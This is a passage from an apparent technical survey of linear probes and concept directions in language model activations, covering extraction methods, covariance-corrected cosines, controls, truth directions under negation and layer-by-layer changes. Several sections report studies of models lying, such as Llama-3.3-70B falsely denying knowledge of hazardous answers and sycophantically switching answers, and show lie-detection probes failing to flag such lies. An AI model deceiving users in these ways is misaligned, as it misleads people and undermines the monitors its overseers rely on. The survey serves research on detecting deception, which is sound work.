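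Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that three extraction methods gave very different directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, such as one to answer in a data format and another to answer in plain prose, and looked for a direction that predicts which instruction it will follow. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and the LDA direction, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between LDA and logistic regression. Random vectors in the same 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. At their best layers, the mean difference predicted 81% of outcomes correctly, logistic regression 92% and LDA 97%.

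Higher accuracy does not make a direction easier to reproduce. Said and colleagues computed directions from separate halves of their data, and the mean differences agreed better between halves than the logistic-regression weights did in all 23 comparisons.

Principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which data vary most, can also extract a concept direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that takes the difference within each pair, subtracts the average difference, and keeps the leading axis of what remains. The sign of this axis is arbitrary, so researchers must choose it using labelled examples. Subtracting the average can also remove the concept itself. If two pairs have the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average is (1, 0), but the leading axis after the subtraction is (0, 1), which is perpendicular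 to the average.

### Cosines in data that vary unevenly

Real activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data effectively occupied fewer than 200 of the 8,192 available dimensions. Two probes may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without classifying anything differently. They therefore compared probes with the covariance-weighted cosine, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine:

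cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test activations, and the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 1, aᵀΣb is 9 − 1 = 8, and aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb are both 10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8. The probes rank examples similarly because both scores depend mainly on the first coordinate. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine predicted transfer much better than the ordinary one.

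Mean differences need the opposite correction, because a large shared component may only reflect an axis along which all activations vary. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the whitened cosine, which has the inverse covariance in place of Σ:

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

For example, two concepts might have mean differences of (10, 1) and (10, −1) on uncorrelated axes with variances of 100 and 1. Their ordinary cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening, which here divides each coordinate by its axis's standard deviation, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The high-variance axis produced almost all of the apparent agreement.

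The two corrections coincide if each probe is the inverse covariance times the corresponding mean difference, as in LDA. Substituting a = Σ⁻¹u and b = Σ⁻¹v gives

aᵀΣb = uᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹v = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

and the terms in the denominator change in the same way. For the mean differences (10, 1) and (10, −1), the LDA probes are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is −0.98. The uncorrected cosine is therefore strongly positive for the mean differences and strongly negative for the probes, while the appropriate correction gives 0 for both. Applying the wrong correction can be worse than applying none: the whitened formula would give −0.8 for the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), instead of 0.8.

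This equality holds only if both formulas use the same matrix Σ, and researchers have to choose which texts to estimate it from. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* uses 600 prompts, half harmful requests and half ordinary instructions. These are too few to cover every dimension, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The paper adopts the usual solution of adding a small constant, here 0.001, to every variance. An axis with a variance of one millionth then receives a weight of about 1,000 instead of a million. The constant therefore affects how much a whitened cosine depends on axes along which the activations hardly vary.

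### Two measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use two measures of whether a representation carries over to new conditions. For example, a study with honest and dishonest answers about geography, biology, history and arithmetic has eight conditions.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions absent from its training data. The researcher trains the classifier on three honest and three dishonest conditions, tests it on the remaining one of each, and averages the accuracy over all 16 such splits. High accuracy is easier to achieve on held-out examples from the training conditions. If the average activations for the eight conditions were all perpendicular, a linear classifier could separate any four from the other four, but its CCGP would be near 50%.

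The parallelism score (PS) compares difference vectors directly. The researcher pairs each of four honest conditions with a different dishonest one, subtracts their average activations, and averages the cosines between the four difference vectors. The researcher repeats this for all 24 possible pairings and keeps the highest average. With two topics and a fixed pairing, the score is the cosine that Yang and colleagues call the abstraction score. Choosing the best pairing raises the score even for random data, so zero is not the right baseline.

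In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to respond "left" or "right" to four made-up words, such as "baf". Occasionally, all the correct responses reversed without notice. A model that had inferred the hidden rule could correct its responses to all four words after a single error, while one that had memorised each word separately had to relearn all four.

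Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which models made this inference with sessions in which they did not. In ordinary tests, a classifier for the current rule had an accuracy of 0.86 with inference and 0.79 without. When it had to generalise from two of the words to the other two (CCGP), its accuracy was 0.85 with inference and 0.75 without. The rule's parallelism score was 0.50 with inference and 0.41 without. Word identity scored about 0.99 on CCGP and 0.96 on parallelism in both groups, so the difference was specific to the rule. The rule classifier generalised fairly well even though the rule's difference vectors were far from parallel, which the error formula of Yang and colleagues allows.

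As a baseline for CCGP and parallelism, Zeng and Wang shuffled the coordinates separately within each condition. This keeps the numbers in each condition but destroys any direction the conditions share. The rule scored above this baseline. Part of the gap between the two groups of sessions may reflect model size, because larger models made the inference more often and also tended to have stronger geometry for the rule.

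Training models solely to make the difference vectors more parallel raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 43%. This suggests that the geometry influences behaviour, but the training used the correct rule for every trial, so it also gave the models information about the task.

### Controls and the errors they catch

An AUROC of 0.9 or a cosine of 0.3 is difficult to interpret without a comparison. Five controls address different sources of error:

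| Control | Comparison | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Results for many random vectors on the same data | Almost any direction would give this result |
| Shuffled labels | The whole procedure after assigning labels at random | The probe overfits, or information leaks from the test data |
| Split-half reliability | Directions from two separate halves of the examples | The direction depends on which examples the researcher happened to use |
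| Several training seeds | Directions from models trained again with different random choices | The direction is peculiar to one training run |
| Texts matched word for word | Examples with and without the concept that share their wording | The direction represents wording |

Random directions can score well when lies and honest answers differ greatly in wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers in which Llama-3.3-70B sometimes falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A direction extracted from deceptive and honest role-play had an AUROC of 0.912, but the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached up to 0.926. Some random directions scored this high because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers.

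They then kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The AUROC of the role-play direction fell to 0.721, again within the range for random directions, whose upper end was now 0.733. Another direction, built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, scored 0.793. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denials after both kinds of question, so the wording of the reply could not separate them. But a text classifier could tell the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time, so differences between the questions could still explain the score.

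A random vector is a weak comparison for ablation because it overlaps very little with any concept's direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found that removing a concept direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%, which is roughly what chance predicts in a space with so many dimensions. Directions for random concepts provide a stricter test. Al Zami and colleagues built directions from randomly chosen roles, and their role-play direction still had a higher average AUROC over five datasets than 97.5% of them. But the improvement from adding ten purpose-written roles was no larger than random additions could produce.

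Testing with shuffled labels reveals errors in the procedure but not misleading cues in the texts. With shuffled labels, the accuracy of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe fell to about 50%, as it should. But a classifier given only a description of each prompt (which instructions conflicted, their order and their style) predicted 80% of outcomes. LDA's accuracy of 97% is well above that baseline, but the mean difference's 81% is barely above it.

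To measure split-half reliability, Said and colleagues divided their topics into two groups, computed a mean difference from each, and took the cosine between the two. They averaged this cosine over 100 random divisions. At the last token, the average cosine across four models ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

Measurement error also limits how similar two directions can appear. If the true directions are identical and each estimate has a split-half agreement of r, the average cosine between the full-data estimates should be about 2r/(1 + r), by a standard correction for measurement error. For r = 0.4, that is 0.57. The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is not the case when the texts used to extract them share content.

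A reproducible direction may still represent the wrong property. At one layer of AfroLlama, the Yoruba sentiment direction had an agreement of 0.94, but it was nearly the same as the direction for sentence length, with a cosine of 0.997. Said and colleagues therefore rejected layers where this cosine reached 0.15.

For directions that fine-tuning may create, reproducibility also depends on whether repeated training runs produce similar directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares misalignment directions from several runs of the same fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison excludes one run that produced only one misaligned response among 251 coherent answers, too few to estimate a direction. Its conclusions therefore apply only to runs with enough misaligned responses to estimate one.

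### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers may call a direction stable because repeated estimates give the same vector, because it still classifies examples correctly, or because adding it still has the same effect on behaviour. A claim about the angle between the honesty and refusal directions requires stable vectors. A monitor requires stable classification, and an intervention requires a stable effect.

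A probe can classify examples reliably even when its vector is poorly determined. In the smallest model that Said and colleagues tested, Yoruba sentiment directions from separate halves of the data had an average cosine of only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly. This can happen because different vectors can give similar scores on the data that occur in practice. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but give similar scores when the second coordinate of every example is close to zero.

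A probe's ranking of statements can carry over to new data even when its detection threshold does not. Al Zami and colleagues trained a standard probe on instructed honest and dishonest statements and tested it on the false denials of knowledge. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but detected none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

A direction that classifies answers accurately may still have little effect on behaviour. For a subset of four conflicts between system and user instructions, the LDA direction of Balp-Straffon and colleagues best separated system-following from user-following answers. Adding it to the activations raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to only 16%. The average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. Each conflict came in two versions, with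 the instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user. With the averaged direction, compliance with the system prompt exceeded 65% in six of these eight cases but stayed near its minimum in the other two.

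## Whether probes find one direction for truth

The truth of a simple statement is easier to label than honesty or sycophancy, which makes it a good test of whether one direction can represent an abstract concept across different kinds of text. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that it can in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements in a dataset formed two visibly separate groups. Researchers still disagree about whether the same direction separates true from false across datasets.

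### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark were responding to the failure of earlier probes on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. After training on five topics, such as animals and cities, these probes did well on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% on the original statements to 37–41% on the negated ones. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

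Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels, did no better. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe that gives the two sentences clearly different probabilities that add up to 1. A probe that only detects "not" meets both conditions, and Levinstein and Herrmann usually got such a probe. Its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 50% and 57%.

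They also saw a more general problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify. The probe may therefore learn "true", "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify". Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Negated sentences rule out one alternative, "true and contains no negation". Ruling out "commonly believed" would require true statements that few people believe, which are much harder to label.

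### Evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark built datasets from fixed templates about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added the opposite of each template. The direction from false to true statements was opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the same for both in the 70-billion-parameter model.

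The proposed explanation involves two features, one for truth and one for close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". True affirmative statements have more of both features than false ones. In negated statements the features conflict. For example, "Beijing is not in China" has the association but is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may rely on either feature or a mixture, whereas training it on both kinds of statement makes it more likely to rely on truth. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

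The likelihood of the text cannot explain these results. Truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 for the affirmative statements about Spanish words but at −0.89 for the negated ones. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.) Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth conflict. Probes might also rely on wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe against a "floor", the score that a classifier can reach from the input text alone. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies against this floor, including one on truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their claims but not others.

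Marks and Tegmark also added each direction, scaled to the average gap between false and true statements, to the activations of false statements and then had the model judge them. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52. However, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. The test statements were affirmative ones about Spanish words, for which truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so this experiment cannot show that the direction represents truth alone.

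### A second axis for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the problem of negation with a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also points towards the true statements among affirmative ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

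Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. After subtraction of μ, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a rectangle:

| Statement | Truth and form | Position along t_G and t_P | Score from a probe trained on affirmative statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 |
| "Paris is in Poland" | False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 |
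| "Paris is not in Poland" | True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 |
| "Paris is not in France" | False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A probe trained on the first two rows learns the direction (1, 2), and the last column gives each position's dot product with it. The probe scores the true affirmative statement above the false one, but it also scores the false negated statement above the true one. A probe along t_G alone, (1, 0), scores both true statements above both false ones.

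In general, the affirmative-only probe gives a true negated statement the score |t_G|² − |t_P|². Its labels for negated statements are therefore inverted if t_P is the longer vector, at chance if the two are equally long, and correct if t_G is longer. The arithmetic is the same as in Yang and colleagues' example of shape and colour, with negation in place of colour. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the relative length of the two vectors also changes with depth. A probe can therefore invert at one layer and transfer well at another.

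Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B from statements on six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. On the unseen topic, t_G classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P misclassified nearly every negated statement. Two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the variation related to truth. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" did not produce a significant third component. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

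Their complete detector also adjusts for negation and for the length of the statement. It was 94% accurate on unseen topics, but so was ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. On these topics, the mixture of training data mattered more than the detector's formula. The detector was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on "and" and "or" sentences (75% against 70%), and its advantage was larger on a small set of lies that the model told in role-play.

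Bürger and colleagues found that two dimensions did not contain all the information related to truth. After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They concluded that some features correlate with truth only within a single topic.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that models have general truth directions, topic-specific ones, and others in between that work for only some domains. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They test it on five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical (whether a described action is wrong).

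They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a short biography of an expert who favours a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the matching honest example, the same expert favours the model's original answer and the model gives that answer again. For expectation-inverted lying, they paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so they labelled it as the lie.

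In Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but reached only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on one domain do not find it.

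The expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies, so a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on it, and a perfect detector of compliance with the instruction would have an AUROC of 1. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they track neither consistently, but a low score on this dataset is not a defect in a truth probe. The probe trained on all domains cannot be a detector of factual truth, because it has to rank false statements above true ones whenever the user has asked for dishonesty.

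The failure on sycophantic lying is more informative about truth. The assistant agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples. Results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly. In that version, every lie is a wrong answer and every honest reply is a right one, so a general truth probe should separate them.

The probes may fail on the sycophancy examples partly because the questions are harder. These examples use school and university science questions, whereas the five other datasets consist mostly of simple claims. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalise considerably worse when the model needs several steps to judge a statement, such as counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Testing the same probes on right and wrong answers to the science questions, without any user's opinion,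 would show how much of the failure is due to sycophancy.

### Separating general from specific directions

The ordinary cosine between two probes gave little indication of whether they would transfer. It was near zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical data. Across all pairs of domains, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56), and the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. In simulated data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine sometimes explained only 1%.

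Some of this success follows from the definition of the weighted cosine, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores closely follow the labels. Any probe whose scores correlate strongly with those scores must also classify that domain well. The 98% figure confirms that the ordinary cosine was the wrong measure, but the weighted cosine does not help to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain.

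To find out which directions the activations contain, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains together, removed the component of every activation along the probe's direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the procedure. This produced five perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on lies about insider trading. They then removed further directions that only some domains share and trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

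A second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues used it to erase information about truth for one domain, such as fictional statements, and then trained new probes on every domain. The accuracy of the probe for the erased domain fell to chance, while the other probes remained accurate on their own data. But these other probes transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which domain had been erased. In a mathematical model fitted to this pattern, most of the truth information lay in directions shared by three to six domains, and less lay in directions that were fully general or fully specific.

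The specific directions are hard to dismiss, because they remain after everything the domains were found to share is removed. The general ones are more doubtful, because joint training can find a "general" direction even when the model has two unrelated representations of truth. Suppose that truth shifts activations only along the first axis for geography and only along the second for arithmetic. The best probes for the two subjects, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, and each is useless on the other subject. Joint training would still find the probe (1, 1), which ranks every true statement above every false one in both subjects. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for their steering results.

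The steering test added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% (0.05 in log terms), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log terms). Effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

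These effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions. Many of those directions came from datasets of facts similar to the test questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment therefore shows that a direction can work as a detector across domains without improving factual recall, but it does not show that general directions are ineffective for every kind of honesty.

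### Does post-training explain sycophancy?

Sycophantic lying is closer to the other kinds of falsehood in base models than in instruct models. Ying and colleagues took probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the instruct version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers infer that the training which turns a base model into an assistant moves sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods, and suggest that this may explain why assistants flatter users more than base models do.

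Results from the Llama models reasonably support the first part of this inference. In two Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart only when the penalty on large weights in the logistic regression was 10,000 times stronger. This penalty affects which direction the probe finds, so the result for Qwen depends partly on the choice of probe.

The explanation of sycophancy is much weaker. Post-training may reward agreement with users and separately change how the model represents sycophantic answers, in which case the change in geometry would not cause the change in behaviour. The instruct model also retains the relevant information, since a probe trained on sycophantic lies still detects them with an AUROC above 0.95. A causal test would have to restore the base model's geometry in the instruct model and measure whether it gives in to users less often. The steering experiment measured factual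 recall, so it does not test this.

### What a failed transfer proves

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from failures of transfer, that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Transfer was better between probes with a higher cosine similarity, with a correlation of 0.59.

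The word "orthogonal" overstates their measurements. They count cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and in the main model's 3,584 dimensions it is about 30 standard deviations from the mean for random vectors. They also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates used mostly different coordinates for different tasks, but individual coordinates have no special status in the residual stream. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions for correct answers on three tests in five models, most of them below 0.17 in absolute value. These are also ordinary cosines, which were close to zero in Ying and colleagues' data even for probes that transferred almost perfectly.

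The experiments on combined tasks are more informative. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially. Even the best weighted sum of the six separate probes did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, and a more complex probe with 16 small neural networks gave no improvement. A probe trained on all seven tasks came close to the results of the task-specific probes, and adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take the result for the sum as further evidence of orthogonality, because they expect overlapping probes to interfere when added. But the sum of parallel vectors points in the same direction as each of them, so this result is also compatible with a shared direction.

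On unseen tasks, probes labelled 34% of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then labelled only 24% of correct answers as correct.

Azizian and colleagues also probed for whether an answer is correct, while Marks and Tegmark probed for whether a statement is true and explicitly excluded the correctness of answers to questions. A model that gives a wrong answer often does not know the right one, so a probe for correctness may mostly detect uncertainty. Uncertainty about a half-remembered name could easily produce different activations from an error in a long calculation. The results of Azizian and colleagues therefore show that detectors of correct answers are often specific to a task, which is compatible with a shared direction for the truth of simple statements.

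If a probe fails to transfer, it does not detect the concept in the new setting, but the model may still represent a single concept. In the negation example, the probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies negated statements backwards, even though t_G is present in every activation and would classify all the statements correctly. Nor does the success of a probe trained on both settings prove that the model represents a single concept, because the probe can succeed by adding unrelated directions.

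Transfer to a domain absent from a varied training set is better evidence for a shared direction. The general direction of Bürger and colleagues transferred to new topics, but the probes of Azizian and colleagues did not transfer to new tasks. The variety of the training data may partly explain the difference. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

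Variety in the training data helps most when it breaks the links between truth and other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on data where truth conflicts with the likelihood of the answer, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or with compliance. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Its success on the compliance test is the least surprising, because its training data resemble that test. Its success on the other two suggests that the earlier probes failed because of their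 training data, and that the same models had a more general linear direction.

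## How concept directions change from layer to layer

Much of the evidence on truth directions comes from a single layer of each model. Bürger and colleagues estimated theirs at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, for example, and Ying and colleagues at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Results can differ at other layers because the direction that separates true from false statements changes from layer to layer.

### What the layers have in common

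Every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it, so vectors from layers 10 and 20 use the same coordinates and have a well-defined cosine. A low cosine between them does not mean that the model has discarded the earlier direction. Let v(ℓ) be the difference of means between true and false statements after layer ℓ. Because the next layer adds an update to each activation,

v(ℓ+1) = v(ℓ) + δ(ℓ+1),

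where δ(ℓ+1) is the average update for true statements minus the average update for false ones. If v(10) is (3, 0) and δ(11) is (0, 4), then v(11) is (3, 4), and its cosine with v(10) is only 0.6. True and false statements still differ by 3 units along the first axis, however. A probe from layer 10 would rank them just as well at layer 11, unless the activations had also become more spread out along that axis.

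Activations also tend to grow longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if ℓ layers add independent updates of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is ℓ. The length is therefore about √ℓ, which is 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. Over that span, a concept's component that stays at length 1 falls from half of the activation's length to a quarter. Growth is faster when the updates point partly along the existing stream, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models whose activations became 1.74 times as long between layers 8 and 11, compared with the factor of about 1.2 that equal and independent updates would give. Some developers prevent the growth by rescaling the stream, as the *Beam Model Technical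 Report* (2026) describes.

Cosines do not depend on activation length, but probe thresholds and steering strengths do. A probe threshold set at layer 4 may be useless at layer 16, and a steering vector of fixed length has less effect where activations are longer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) attributes the breakdown of its steering results at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model, 92% of the way through, to much longer activations there.

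### A truth probe that is inverted in early layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate truth probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma instruct models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and tested each probe on the 30% of statements held out of training. Six sets (F0 to F5) are about the locations of cities, and three (A1 to A3) are about arithmetic. The table also gives the share of the variation in activations that lies along the truth probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

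| Task | What a typical statement asserts | Share of variation along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | Exactly two of two listed cities are in France | 3.3% |
| F4 | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| F5 | Of six listed cities, exactly two are in Germany and one is in Greece | 1.1% |
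| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for simple facts (F0) was nearly perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. From layer 4 to layer 10, however, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated facts (F1), which means that it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. It began to classify negated facts correctly in the middle layers. Results on F0 alone are therefore not enough to choose a suitable layer.

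Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal using two directions from Bürger and colleagues, a general truth direction t_G and a polarity-sensitive direction t_P that reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was declining.

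These figures fit the earlier calculation, in which a probe trained on affirmative statements separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the shares of variance are proportional to squared lengths, t_P was almost twice as long as t_G at layer 7, so the probe should label negated statements the wrong way round. At layer 12 the two lengths were equal, so the labels should change from inverted to correct there.

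The two-dimensional structure that Bürger and colleagues reported therefore describes one stage of processing. The two axes are about equally important at layer 12, the layer they used, at least in the closely related model that Poulis and colleagues tested. An analysis of layer 7 alone would have found mainly the polarity-sensitive axis, and an analysis of a late layer mainly the general one.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes capture surface features such as sentence polarity. But the F0 probe cannot simply be detecting the word "not", because all its training statements are affirmative and it still separates the true ones from the false. A probe with an AUROC near 0 also separates the two classes as well as one with an AUROC near 1, but ranks them in reverse. The F0 probe may instead detect whether the city and the country belong together, an explanation Marks and Tegmark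 proposed for negated statements in general. If so, early layers of Llama represent the link between Paris and France, and later layers combine it with the "not" to represent whether the whole sentence is true.

### Statements that take several steps to check

Truth became linearly readable in early to middle layers for F0 to F3, but only in late layers for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks. This is probably because a model can't represent whether "37 + 15 = 52" is correct until it has computed the sum, and earlier research suggests that models do arithmetic in their middle and late layers. Counting also requires a model to keep intermediate results. The exception is F3, which a model can solve without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. Its probes became accurate at about the same depth as those for F2, which also requires checking two facts.

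The directions for harder tasks were also weaker. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. Both were tested on the same statements, so the F3 probe transferred poorly even though the activations contained information about F4. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities to find out where the difficulty begins. Performance dropped when the list reached three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

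A similar limit appeared in arithmetic, where a probe trained on two operations (A2) scored below 0.65 on three (A3). But a probe trained on single operations (A1) had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city tasks (F0 to F2). In these experiments, transfer depended more on the number of steps than on whether a statement was about numbers or cities.

Two other factors could explain why the directions for harder statements are weak. Harder statements are longer, so length could contribute. The models may also have misjudged many of the statements, since Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often they judged them correctly. If a model often miscounts, its activations may represent its own wrong answer well, and a probe for the correct answer would still do badly. All these results come from statements presented without an instruction, and adding an instruction to judge their correctness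 also changes the directions.

### Directions that turn and then turn more slowly

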